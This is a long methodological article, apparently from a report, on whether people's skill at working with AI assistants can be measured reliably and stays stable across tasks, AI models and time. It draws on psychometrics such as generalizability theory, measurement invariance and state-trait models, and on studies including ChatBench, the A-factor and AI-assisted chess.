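Some people may do better with AI because they can better judge what information it has and what they need to tell it. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know and want "theory of mind", and it predicts how well people work in human teams. Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate users' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as noticing that the AI lacked information, asking it to justify an answer and pointing out its mistakes.

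People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear relationship with how well they did alone. The difference between the two effects was 0.65, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.02 to 1.26). A narrower rating, which ignored things like saying hello, gave a clearer difference of 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57). The original ratings correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that was unrelated to $\theta$, so they explain only about 5% of its variance.

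The ratings also came from the same messages that users sent to get help. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a clear, complete question could earn a high rating and a good reply even if the user never thought about what the AI knew. They found that people with higher ratings received better replies, but GPT-4.1 graded both the messages and the replies, so any bias in its grading could have affected both measures. The clearest relationship in that analysis was that replies were worse the further users' messages departed from the wording of the original question.

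Perspective-taking also varied from question to question, and users tended to get better replies when they showed more of it than they usually did. If perspective-taking is part of the skill, then some of the skill varies within a single sitting.

### What "stable" means in this study

Riedl and Weidmann describe $\kappa$ as a "stable collaborative ability", but they estimated each person's $\kappa$ only once, from nine questions in one sitting. They estimated unassisted ability twice, but the two rounds were minutes apart.

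The evidence suggests that skill with AI is consistent across questions. Riedl and Weidmann tested whether some people gain most from AI on hard questions and others on easy ones. Adding such differences to the model didn't improve its predictions (the expected log predictive density fell by 1.7, with a standard error of 1.2). The test had an 80% chance of detecting differences as large as 16% of the variance in people's overall gains, so it could have missed smaller ones.

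Because each person had one subject and one chatbot, we also can't tell whether someone who solved maths problems well with GPT-4o would have done well at moral reasoning with Llama. Completely different rankings on a later repeat of the test would also be consistent with what Riedl and Weidmann measured.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Most employers won't fit a Bayesian model. They could instead give candidates one test with AI and a similar one without, and treat the difference between the scores as skill with AI. But that difference is often much less reliable than either score.

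Suppose both scores have a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, so that 20 of the 100 is error, and they correlate at 0.6. The variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 60 = 80. If the errors are unrelated, they add up to 40, so half the variance of the difference is error. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the general formula for two scores with equal variances:

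$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho_{11} + \rho_{22} - 2\rho_{12}}{2 - 2\rho_{12}} = \frac{0.8 + 0.8 - 1.2}{2 - 1.2} = 0.5$$

Here $\rho_{11}$ and $\rho_{22}$ are the reliabilities of the two scores and $\rho_{12}$ is their correlation. Subtracting removes much of what the scores have in common, such as general knowledge, but not the error. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in laboratory tests of attention, where researchers routinely subtract a baseline. When subtraction removes differences between people, error makes up a larger share of what remains.

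Short tests make the difference between solo and assisted scores even less reliable. If a 20-question solo test has a reliability of 0.8, a three-question version would have one of about 0.38. If the assisted test and the underlying relationship between the abilities stayed the same, the reliability of the difference would drop from 0.5 to 0.3.

A reliable difference between assisted and unassisted scores can also be misleading, because it may mostly reflect how poorly people do without AI. AI tends to narrow the gaps between people, so suppose that assisted scores have a standard deviation of 5 and unassisted scores have one of 10. The reliability of the difference rises to about 0.62, but the difference now correlates at −0.87 with the unassisted score. An employer who hired the people with the largest gains would mostly hire people who had done badly alone. Riedl and Weidmann's model has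 a similar pattern, with a person's gain from AI correlating at −0.89 with $\theta$.

Subtracting sometimes works reasonably well. Mohiyeddini notes that differences can be reliable if both tests are reliable and people's true changes vary a lot. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* explains that the formula assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. If a headache lowers both of a candidate's scores, part of the error cancels out, and the difference is more reliable than the formula indicates.

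*The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* (Lord, 1958) argues that even an unreliable difference between scores can be useful. If scores are normally distributed, a difference with a reliability of 0.5 puts 75% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That might be accurate enough to decide who gets extra training, but not who gets a job.

This noise has much less effect on averages over hundreds of people, though they still depend on the statistical model. In an earlier version of their study, Riedl and Weidmann estimated average gains of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. In the November 2026 version, they estimated gains of 24 and 16 points from the same experiment.

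### The A-factor

Li, Deng and Chen (2025), in *From G-Factor to A-Factor*, looked for a general skill with AI. Across three studies with 517 participants in total, they had people do a variety of tasks with AI and used factor analysis to see whether those who did well on one also did well on the others. The title refers to the g-factor, the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests.

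In the first study, with 85 people, one dominant factor accounted for 44% of the variance across tasks. The second study, with 286 people, produced an 18-item test of communicating with the AI, generating creative ideas, evaluating content and working step by step. In the third, 146 people took this test in a laboratory, and their scores predicted how well they did on complex creative tasks involving language. The scores predicted performance in other domains less well.

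The 44% is hard to interpret by itself. If the first study had used four tasks, all equally related, an average correlation of about 0.26 would have produced it. With ten tasks, the correlation would have needed to be 0.38. Either way, more than half of the variance was specific to particular tasks or due to chance. A sample of 85 is also small for deciding how many factors there are.

Li and colleagues also found that IQ, education, previous experience with AI and AI training all predicted people's scores. This would be expected if the test measured a real skill that some people learn faster than others, but also if it mostly measured intelligence and education. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the scores still predict performance with AI among people of equal intelligence and education.

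Neither the A-factor nor $\kappa$ is evidence about more complex work with AI agents. Peh and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, a review by Verí had found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to control agents, such as setting their permissions and recovering from their errors.

### Other explanations for a common factor

General intelligence is the most obvious alternative explanation. Riedl and Weidmann partly control for it by separating $\kappa$ from performance on similar questions without AI. But each person's solo questions cover only one subject. Someone with average maths and excellent reading comprehension could do unusually well in the AI phase, where they have to follow a written explanation. This would raise their estimated collaborative ability, although it might reflect their general intelligence.

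Differences in effort can produce a common factor without any difference in skill. Suppose 30% of participants rush and get half of all tasks right, while the other 70% take care and get 80% right. Within each group, everyone is equally skilled. Two tests of 20 tasks each would still correlate at about 0.67, because the same people would rush through both.

General effort should also affect the solo questions, so it can't easily explain why $\theta$ and $\kappa$ differ. Willingness to type out a long question could explain the difference, because it matters only with the chatbot. ChatBench participants couldn't paste, and those who shortened or paraphrased the question risked a worse reply. Riedl and Weidmann control for the length and number of messages when they study the quality of the replies, but not when they estimate $\kappa$. Some people with a high $\kappa$ may simply have been more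 willing to type, an advantage that would disappear in an office where everyone can paste.

Writing skill is harder to separate from skill with AI, since asking a chatbot for help usually means writing. In ChatBench, users who wrote in a more complex style got better replies. The A-factor test predicted results on language tasks in particular, which also fits the idea that writing skill explains the results. An employer could use an ordinary writing test if skill with AI is just writing skill. But if writing is only one part of it, good writers should still differ in how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

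People may also have learned how a particular product behaves. ChatBench called its assistant "AI Chatbot", but regular ChatGPT users would still have had practice with models like GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann argue that experience can't explain why the same user's perspective-taking and the AI's replies vary together from one question to the next. This is a good argument about that variation, but experience could still explain why some people do better than others on average. Testing the same people with several unfamiliar assistants would help distinguish product knowledge from a broader skill.

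Finally, a common factor could reflect only which assistant people had, as it would among the candidates who pasted every task into theirs. In Riedl and Weidmann's main equation, $\kappa$ describes the person together with the model they were assigned, although another version of the equation separates out the model's average contribution.

A strong AI can also hide real differences between users. Peh and colleagues point out that nobody screened the ChatBench questions for how well the AI could answer them alone, so some are very easy for it. In elementary maths, for example, GPT-4o got 99% right in free replies.

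## Testing stability across tasks, AI models and settings

The ChatBench data can't show whether anyone's skill would carry over to other tasks or another AI. To find out, a tester has to give the same people several tasks and several AI assistants, then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the people. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for doing this.

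### How generalizability theory works

The tester starts by choosing the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could have been different. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) gives the example of five soldiers who take a revolver test on two occasions, at two stations, while four observers score them. The facets here are occasion, station and observer. For a worker using AI, the main facets are the task, the AI model, the marker and the day.

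Next, the tester crosses the facets, so that every worker does every task with every AI. If half the workers used one AI and half used another, the tester couldn't tell better workers from workers with a better AI.

The third step is to split the variance in scores into components. Suppose Ana scores 8 on a report and 4 on a spreadsheet, while Boris scores 4 and 8. Both people average 6, and so do both tasks. All the variation comes from the person-by-task interaction, meaning that who does better depends on the task.

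With more data, an analysis of variance gives a "mean square" for each source of variation. Suppose a firm's workers do ten tasks with each of three AI assistants, and the mean squares are 11.80 for people, 1.80 for person by task, 1.60 for person by AI and 0.60 for the residual, which includes chance. A worker's average with one assistant covers ten tasks, so the person-by-AI mean square contains the residual plus ten times the person-by-AI variance. That variance is (1.60 − 0.60)/10 = 0.10. A worker's average on one task covers three assistants, so the person-by-task variance is (1.80 − 0.60)/3 = 0.40. The variance between people is (11.80 − 1.80 − 1.60 + 0.60)/30 = 0.30.

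Finally, the tester computes the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in average scores that would carry over to other tasks and AIs:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_t n_m}}$$

Here $p$ is person, $t$ is task and $m$ is AI model, and $n_t$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of tasks and AI models. For ten tasks with one AI model, the coefficient is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.06) = 0.60. If the firm tested the same workers on ten other tasks with another AI model, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.60.

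| Design | Attempts per worker | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, one AI | 10 | 0.60 |
| 30 tasks, one AI | 30 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited tasks, one AI | unlimited | 0.75 |
| 10 tasks, each done with three AIs | 30 | 0.76 |
| 30 tasks, ten with each of three AIs | 30 | 0.82 |

With one AI, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.75 however many tasks are used, because adding tasks does not average out the person-by-AI variance of 0.10. The last design, in which the three AIs get different tasks, gives the highest coefficient for the same number of attempts. It also avoids having workers do each task three times and remember their earlier answers.

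### Treating the AI as a facet

If the firm has only one assistant and doesn't care about the others, the AI is fixed, as Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, and the person-by-AI variance counts as part of what the firm wants to know. The coefficient for ten tasks becomes (0.30 + 0.10)/0.50 = 0.80. The same scores therefore support a claim about this assistant quite well, and much better than they support a claim about assistants in general. The 0.80 no longer applies when the firm changes its assistant.

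Both figures concern workers' rank. If the firm cares about their score levels, differences between tasks or AIs that raise or lower everyone's scores also count as error. Suppose the variance between tasks' average scores is 0.30 and the variance between AIs' average scores is 0.20. With ten tasks and one randomly chosen AI, the coefficient for levels is 0.30/(0.50 + 0.03 + 0.20), or about 0.41.

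We know little about how large these components are for real workers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with several generations of models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The quality of the AI's own output rose steadily with the computing power behind it, but that of people's AI-assisted work stayed flat. This suggests that a better model doesn't always improve everyone's work. We can't infer the person-by-AI component from a flat average, however, because different people could be doing best with each generation.

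The AI's randomness is another source of error, because each candidate normally sees only one of the responses a pinned model could give. Peh and colleagues treat this randomness as a facet nested within each person and task. When a candidate does a task only once, testers can't tell whether a bad result came from bad luck with the AI or from a weakness at that task. But they can replay the same input many times to estimate how much of the error comes from the AI.

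If 0.20 of the residual variance in the example came from the AI's randomness, a perfectly consistent assistant would raise the ten-task coefficient for one fixed AI only from 0.80 to 0.83. Replaying pasted prompts may also give the wrong figure for skilled users. They might correct a bad reply, reducing the effect of randomness on their scores, or an early difference could change the course of a long conversation.

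Repeating a test under the same conditions can make its scores look more general than they are. Kishore illustrates this with simulated data in which three AI models rate 120 pieces of student writing. When the same model rated the writing repeatedly with the same prompt, the agreement between its ratings was .91 to .94. But the reliability coefficient for a single rating was only .74 once differences between models and prompts counted as error. Using five ratings from one model raised it to .78, while using one rating from each of three models raised it to .87.

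Kishore also built in a bias towards longer answers. All three models shared the bias, so its effect counted as a real difference between pieces of writing and inflated the coefficient. In a test of skill with AI, differences in people's patience with typing could inflate the coefficient in the same way.

### Why performance depended on the task before AI

Educational researchers found a large person-by-task component in test scores long before chatbots. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) analysed tests in which trained observers or markers scored people on realistic tasks. For example, schoolchildren worked out which electrical components were hidden in a box, and riflemen set up a helicopter landing zone.

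| Test | Share of variance from person by task | Tasks needed for a coefficient of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| California science assessment | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 35 |

Differences between markers were negligible, so one well-trained marker was probably enough. But people who did well on one task often did badly on the next. Supporters of these tests argued that this was because the subjects were too broad or the tasks too dissimilar. However, Shavelson and colleagues found that performance varied considerably even across the six mystery boxes, which all tested the same knowledge of circuits.

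Some of this variation may come from the day rather than the task. Most people did each task only once, so a lapse of attention would look like a weakness at that task. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up, acknowledges this objection from Cronbach and others. In the one dataset with repeated tasks, 26 students did two science tasks in May and again in October. The person-by-task component was 32% of the variance, but another 59% came from students doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. Stable differences between students accounted for only 4%, partly because nearly all the students scored highly.

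Students' scores also depended on how they were tested. Shavelson and colleagues compared direct observation, students' own notebooks, computer simulations and short written answers. Scores from two randomly chosen methods correlated at only .42 on average, although notebook scores correlated well with observation scores (.71 and .84 on the two tasks). Similarly, a worker's results in a chat window might poorly predict how well they supervise an AI agent.

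AI could make the person-by-task component larger or smaller. If a worker does badly on spreadsheets because she doesn't know the formulas, an assistant that supplies them could remove that weakness. But if the assistant is unreliable on some tasks and only some workers notice, it would create new differences between workers on those tasks. Results from before AI are a good reason to test people on many tasks, but we can't infer from them how many tasks a test with AI would need.

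### Habits that did not carry over

*Principal Trait Analysis* looks for consistency in how people behave with AI. Ikram and colleagues analysed the 171 students' 1,540 sessions with an LLM tutor, as well as 2,774 sessions in which professional developers used coding agents on real software.

The researchers derived the traits in four stages. First, GPT-5.5 read each session and wrote up to five observations about the person's behaviour, such as pasting an error message without saying what they had tried. In some versions, theories of learning or software engineering guided the observations. Second, software grouped similar observations into clusters, and a language model named and described each cluster. Third, a much smaller model rated every session from 1 to 5 on each trait. Fourth, the researchers chose ten traits that varied widely between people and overlapped little. They did this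 without looking at exam results or success at coding, so they couldn't pick the traits that predicted best.

The student traits found without a guiding theory explained exam results much better in autumn than in spring. The spring gain of 5.5 percentage points may be mostly chance, because ten meaningless traits would have added 4 or 5 points if the 342 exam results were split about evenly between the semesters.

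Ikram and colleagues applied the model from each semester unchanged to the other. Adding the autumn traits to earlier exam results reduced the variance explained in spring by 17.1 points, while adding the spring traits increased the variance explained in autumn by 3.8 points. Traits based on theories of learning made predictions worse in both directions, by 11.4 and 3.2 points.

For developers, the baseline model, which used their earlier success, explained 6.3% of the variance in how well sessions went. Adding the traits explained another 3.4 percentage points on sessions from developers who were not in the training data, a small but statistically significant gain. Setting clear limits on the agent's work correlated with success, and giving it detailed evidence about a bug correlated with failure. Developers may supply more evidence when a bug is hard to fix, so the second correlation doesn't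 mean they should withhold it.

Most traits stayed level, although students' questions became slightly more specific and included slightly more context during the semester. Developers' scores on the traits that predicted success or failure were flat or fell slightly. Ikram and colleagues concluded that the traits do not fit the traditional definition of a skill because they improved so little and transferred so poorly. They also warned against using the traits to grade students or evaluate employees without further validation.

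This is weaker evidence against a stable skill with AI than it might seem. The exams measured what students had learned about the subject, and a student could be good at working with AI without learning much from it. The ratings were also noisy. On ten sessions, two experienced tutors agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and each agreed less with the model (0.23 and 0.34). The tutors agreed no better than chance on how much task material a student provided, yet this was one of the four individually significant predictors of autumn exam results among the traits found without a theory. A habit that researchers can't measure consistently could fail to predict results in another semester even if the habit itself is stable.

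### Help on one task and harm on another

The same AI can have very different effects on different tasks. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half completed 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The others recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential. Each consultant first completed a task without AI, then did this work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it.

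The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good work on the shoe tasks from simple prompts. They designed the brand case so that pasting the materials into GPT-4 would lead to the wrong answer, because the spreadsheet pointed to one brand but details in the interview notes pointed to another.

| Group | Quality of shoe work (out of 10) | Correct on the brand case |
|---|---|---|
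| No AI | 4.4 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and overview | 5.9 | 60% |

Consultants using AI also completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that on the brand case, they tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and reach the wrong answer as a result.

Different consultants did each set of tasks, so the results don't show that consultants' skill with AI was unstable. We can't tell whether those who used GPT-4 best on one set would have used it worst on the other. A generalizability study needs scores from the same people, and these results only compare group averages. They do show that an employer can't infer from good work on the shoe tasks that a consultant will use AI well on the brand case.

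A stable skill could produce this pattern. Suppose one consultant always checks the AI's analysis against the original documents and another never does. Both might do well on the shoe tasks, where the AI makes few important mistakes, but only the first would solve the brand case. This difference would appear in a generalizability study as person-by-task variance, even though neither consultant has changed. Researchers could distinguish a stable checking skill from inconsistency by testing whether the same people succeed on several tasks that need checking, but the experiment had only one such task.

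The results for the prompting overview are harder to reconcile with a single general skill. The overview slightly improved the shoe work but seemed to make the brand results worse, whereas it should have helped with both if it had made people better at using AI in general. The worse brand results could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the overview may have increased people's trust in GPT-4 rather than their skill. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can help with a task on which earlier AI hurt performance.

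Results also depend on what is scored. Markers who didn't know the right answer to the brand case rated the recommendations of consultants using AI as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict when 20 professionals used the same agent for one data analysis task. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. An employer who scored completion could therefore rank these workers quite differently from one who scored validity.

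### Measurement invariance

Comparing scores across AI models requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same score represents the same amount of skill with each model. Researchers usually test this with a factor model, in which the expected score on one part of a test is

$$E(x) = \nu + \lambda\eta$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is the person's level of the construct, the loading $\lambda$ is how strongly the score depends on $\eta$, and the intercept $\nu$ is the expected score of someone with $\eta = 0$.

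*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which deals with survey data, describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the same construct in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that researchers can compare how the construct relates to other variables. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need to compare averages. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* explains that people with the same level of the construct then have the same expected score in every group.

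Suppose a firm tests how well its workers catch an AI assistant's mistakes, and the test has an intercept of 30 and a loading of 10. Workers whose skill is one standard deviation below average, average and one above would be expected to score 20, 30 and 40. The firm then switches to an assistant that corrects many of its own mistakes, so the intercept rises to 36 and the loading falls to 4. The same workers' expected scores become 32, 36 and 40. The weakest seem to have improved by 12 points and the strongest not at all, although nobody's skill has changed. A rising AI floor has much the same effect.

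Configural invariance fails if the new assistant changes what the test measures. A task that once required workers to find mistakes might now mainly require them to decide what the assistant may do without asking. In that case, no adjustment would make the scores comparable.

### Linking scores when the AI changes

Peh and colleagues treat a change of AI model as a change of test form, like giving candidates a new set of exam questions. Testers use anchor items, which are tasks that appear in both forms, to link the new scores to the old scale. If people do worse on the anchors, testers infer that their ability has fallen, assuming the anchors are as hard as before.

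Changes in how test questions are presented can also distort measurements of human performance. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 1986 results of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey in the United States, seemed to show a substantial fall in reading performance among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Zwick (1992) attributes the apparent drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions.

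*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Education Week, 1988) reported that a panel of experts had concluded that the drop came from changes in the test's design and administration, not a real decline. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real. A later analysis found only a slight decline between 1984 and 1986, followed by a recovery in 1988. Education Week (1990) quoted its advice not to change the measure when measuring change.

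A firm can't follow that advice indefinitely if its provider retires the old model. Reusing the same tasks isn't enough either, because a task's difficulty depends partly on the AI. Suppose every worker in a group has ability $\theta = 1$, and in March they take four anchor tasks of difficulty 0. With item response curves of slope 1, they pass each task 73% of the time. By June, the firm has switched assistants. The workers still pass two of the tasks 73% of the time, but they pass the other two only 38% of the time, because the new assistant makes subtler mistakes on them. Their average has fallen to about 55%. A tester who assumes the difficulties are unchanged would estimate their ability at about 0.2, and might conclude that they had lost most of their advantage over the average worker.

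Here, the separate results suggest that two tasks changed in difficulty, since a general loss of skill should have affected all four. The tester could stop using those two as anchors. But if the new assistant had made every task harder by about 0.8, the workers would have passed each one about 55% of the time. A decline in everyone's skill, with no change in difficulty, would produce the same scores. Adding more anchor tasks of the same kind wouldn't help the tester tell which had happened.

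Tasks done without AI would stay equally difficult when the model changes, but they would link scores only for unassisted ability, which is related to collaborative ability but distinct from it. Tasks that require information that arrives late are better candidates, because their minimum difficulty for someone who simply copies the AI's output doesn't depend on the model. A better assistant could still make them easier for someone who uses it carefully.

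While the provider still offers the old model, the firm can compare the two assistants by randomly assigning half the workers to each in June. If workers with the old assistant still pass 73% of the time and those with the new one pass 55%, the change of assistant explains the drop. If both groups pass 55%, the workers have probably become less skilled. The firm needs enough workers for random assignment to produce similar groups.

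## Testing stability over time

Even if a firm keeps the same assistant and the same kinds of tasks, a test on one day can't show whether a worker's skill will last. Anything peculiar to that day affects every task in the sitting. A worker who slept badly will miss mistakes in both halves of the test, and one who spent the previous week using the same assistant will do better in both. In either case, the two halves will agree and the test will look reliable. Riedl and Weidmann estimated collaborative ability from nine questions in one sitting, so their estimates may partly reflect how people were doing that day.

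### Trait, occasion and error

Latent state–trait theory separates what is lasting in a person's scores from what belongs to the day. Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015), in *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised*, gave it its current form. Its starting point, according to *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, is that nobody ever measures a trait in a "situational vacuum". In its simplest form, a person's score at sitting $t$ is

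$$Y_t = \xi + \zeta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The trait, $\xi$ (xi), is what the person brings to every sitting. The state residual, $\zeta_t$ (zeta), is the effect of that day's situation, including how this person reacts to it. The error, $\varepsilon_t$, is the chance variation that remains within the sitting. The classical model of test scores treats $\xi + \zeta_t$ as a single true score, so it can't distinguish a good worker from a worker having a good day.

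Suppose the trait accounts for 0.45 of the variance in workers' scores, the occasion for 0.25 and error for 0.30. Reliability within one sitting is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the workers are tested in March and again in June, the two sets of scores will have only the trait in common, because the occasion effects and errors are new each time. The expected correlation between the two sittings is therefore 0.45. At that correlation, about 65% of the workers who were above average in March would be above average again in June. An employer who mistook 0.70 for the correlation would expect about 75%.

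Testing on two days raises the correlation with later results more than making the test longer does. Doubling the number of tasks raises reliability to 0.82, but the correlation with an equally long test in June rises only to 0.53. Even with unlimited tasks, that correlation can't exceed 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. If the firm instead gives the original test on two different days and averages the results, the correlation with another two-day average is 0.62, using the same number of tasks as the doubled test.

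A tester needs at least two sittings, with two scores from each, to estimate the three shares. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* describes a simple method that splits the test from each sitting in half. Suppose each half has a variance of 100, halves from the same sitting have a covariance of 70, and halves from different sittings have a covariance of 45. The trait variance is then 45, the occasion variance is 70 − 45 = 25, and the remaining 30 is error. With as few as ten people, the estimates are nearly unbiased but can still be very imprecise. For example, a correlation of 0.45 among ten people has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.84.

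Testers can use generalizability theory for much the same purpose if they treat the day of testing as a facet. *Interrelationships Between Latent State-Trait Theory and Generalizability Theory* (2022) explains that both theories divide the variation in scores into systematic parts and error. Latent state–trait theory focuses on separating traits from states, while generalizability theory can handle several sources of error at once.

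*Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis*, a paper on a psychiatric questionnaire, points out that a measure can be perfectly reliable and still have a low correlation between sittings if what it measures depends strongly on the situation. If skill with AI depended mostly on how motivated people felt that day, an accurate test would rank workers differently in March and June. Performance would be a good proxy for capability on the day of the test, but that capability wouldn't be stable over time.

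A high correlation can also be misleading if the sittings are close together. According to *On the Definition of Latent-State-Trait Models With Autoregressive Effects*, the simple model is often inappropriate over short intervals because effects carry over from one occasion to the next. A worker absorbed in a project on Monday will probably still be absorbed in it on Tuesday. If the occasion effects on the two days correlate at 0.4, the expected correlation in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and a tester who ignored the carry-over would attribute the extra 0.10 to the trait.

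An occasion share of 0.25 would be high for an ordinary mental test. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests of abilities such as memory and reasoning, and repeated each test two weeks later. Most of the variance came from traits and measurement error, some from the particular task, and very little from the occasion. They also cite a study of applicants for airline pilot jobs, who took five tests twice, on average 214 days apart. In that study, the occasion accounted for 5% of the variance and stable differences between people for 71%.

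We don't know whether skill with AI is as stable as memory. Typing out a long question or checking an answer depends on effort, which probably varies more from day to day than memory does. A provider may also change the assistant overnight, which adds some variation.

### Eighteen years of chess with computers

The most direct evidence that skill with AI lasts comes from the preprint *Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, which reports five studies. It uses "AIQ" to mean how well a person can do many different kinds of tasks with AI. Stratosphere Networks' *What’s your team’s artificial intelligence quotient (AIQ)?* (2024) attributes a version with five studies to researchers at MIT and three Chinese universities and dates it to April 2024, so the chatbots in those studies were probably far behind today's.

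Study 1 used 18 years of results from chess tournaments worldwide in which people played with AI. Study 2 followed people through three waves of AI-assisted games of renju, a relative of five-in-a-row. In both, individuals' performance with AI was stable over time after the researchers controlled for the person's own capability and the AI's. However, the preprint's abstract gives no sample sizes, coefficients or intervals for any of the five studies. "Stable" could mean a year-to-year correlation of 0.3 or 0.8, and these would justify very different hiring decisions.

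Chess is a reasonable place to look for a skill at using computers that is separate from skill at the task itself. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cites former world champion Garry Kasparov's account of tournaments that allowed computer help. Kasparov thought that managing several chess programs (engines) effectively could make up for weaker chess. If so, some people should keep doing better with engines than their own chess would predict.

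Whether Study 1 shows this depends on how well its controls work. Suppose results with AI depend only on chess skill and chance. Each year's results correlate at 0.7 with true chess skill, so results from two years correlate at 0.49. If the researcher controls for chess ratings, which measure chess skill with a reliability of 0.8, the two years' results still correlate at about 0.16. This remaining correlation would look like a stable skill with AI, but it would come from chess skill that the ratings missed.

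Another problem with ratings is that they compare players with their contemporaries, so the same rating can represent better chess at the end of 18 years than at the start. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2026), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of their own moves had risen over four decades as computers improved. Controlling for ratings could also remove part of what the researcher wants to find. Someone who is good at learning from an engine will become a better player, and the adjustment will count that improvement as chess skill.

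The strength of the AI is harder to control for, because contestants don't all use the same one. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves of human–computer teams with those of computers playing alone. Its author first judged the moves with an engine called Rybka 3. Many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the comparison, so the author repeated the analysis with a different engine. Contestants' computers differ too. If one contestant always has a faster machine than the others and the data record only the engine's name, that contestant will do unusually well year after year. The same bias would arise if some people always updated their software sooner.

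It also matters how well the engine would have done alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* recommends comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together wherever possible. Without a result for the AI alone, we can tell whether the AI helped the person, but not whether the person added anything. Once engines are much better than people, a contestant can do well by rarely overruling the engine. Knowing when not to overrule it may be a lasting skill, but the engine then does so well alone that there is little room to measure what the person adds.

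A study like the renju one can avoid some of these problems, since researchers who run the games can give everyone the same AI. Three waves are also much more informative than two. If each person has a fixed trait and separate good and bad days, the first and third waves should correlate as strongly as the first and second, but if skill drifts gradually, the correlation should be lower across the longer gap. For example, if true skill in each wave correlates at 0.8 with true skill in the wave before, and nothing else links the waves, true skill in the first and third will correlate at only 0.64.

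### From board games to office work

Even a convincing result in chess might not apply to office work. A chess engine recommends a move, usually with a number for how good the position is, and the game soon shows whether the player was right to follow or reject it. Someone using a chatbot to write a report has to decide what the report is for, explain this to the chatbot and judge a fluent answer that comes with no score. Any mistakes may come to light months later or never. Judgement about when to trust the AI probably carries over, but a person could know when to trust a chess engine without knowing when to trust an AI's legal advice.

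The other three AIQ studies are closer to office work. In Study 3, people did a variety of tasks with ChatGPT, and the researchers extracted a general factor from their results, as Li and colleagues did for the A-factor. Studies 4 and 5 replicated this in larger samples. In those studies, the factor also predicted performance on a new task with ChatGPT on the same day and later performance on other new tasks with different AIs (a renju program and Google's Gemini).

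The later predictions are the most important result for the stability claim, because the day, the task and the AI all changed at once. Neither a temporary good mood nor familiarity with ChatGPT alone could explain them. The researchers also preregistered Study 5, recording their plans in advance, so they are less likely to have picked a favourable analysis afterwards.

The predictions are more useful when the correlation is stronger. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.15 is statistically significant, but it leaves 98% of the variation in later performance unexplained. This result would be evidence that something lasts, but it would be little help in choosing between two job applicants.

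The controls also leave alternative explanations open. Across the studies, the researchers controlled for IQ, social intelligence, knowledge about AI "and/or" computer literacy, so some studies may not have included all four. The list omits writing skill and how well people would have done the same tasks without AI. General writing skill lasts for years and helps with most chatbots, so it could explain some of the stability. It is a less plausible explanation for success at renju, although people who concentrate well might do better at both renju and the tasks used to predict it.

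This problem applies to any retest of AI-assisted performance. Suppose unassisted ability is perfectly stable and correlates at 0.64 with collaborative ability in both March and June. The 0.64 is Riedl and Weidmann's estimate from their subsample with six solo questions. Even if nothing else in collaborative ability carried over between the two months, error-free measurements of it would still correlate at 0.64², or about 0.41. A retest correlation of 0.4 would therefore be no evidence that anything specific to working with AI had lasted. The tester also needs solo scores, to check whether the part of AI-assisted performance that solo scores don't explain persists too.

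### Retests of habits

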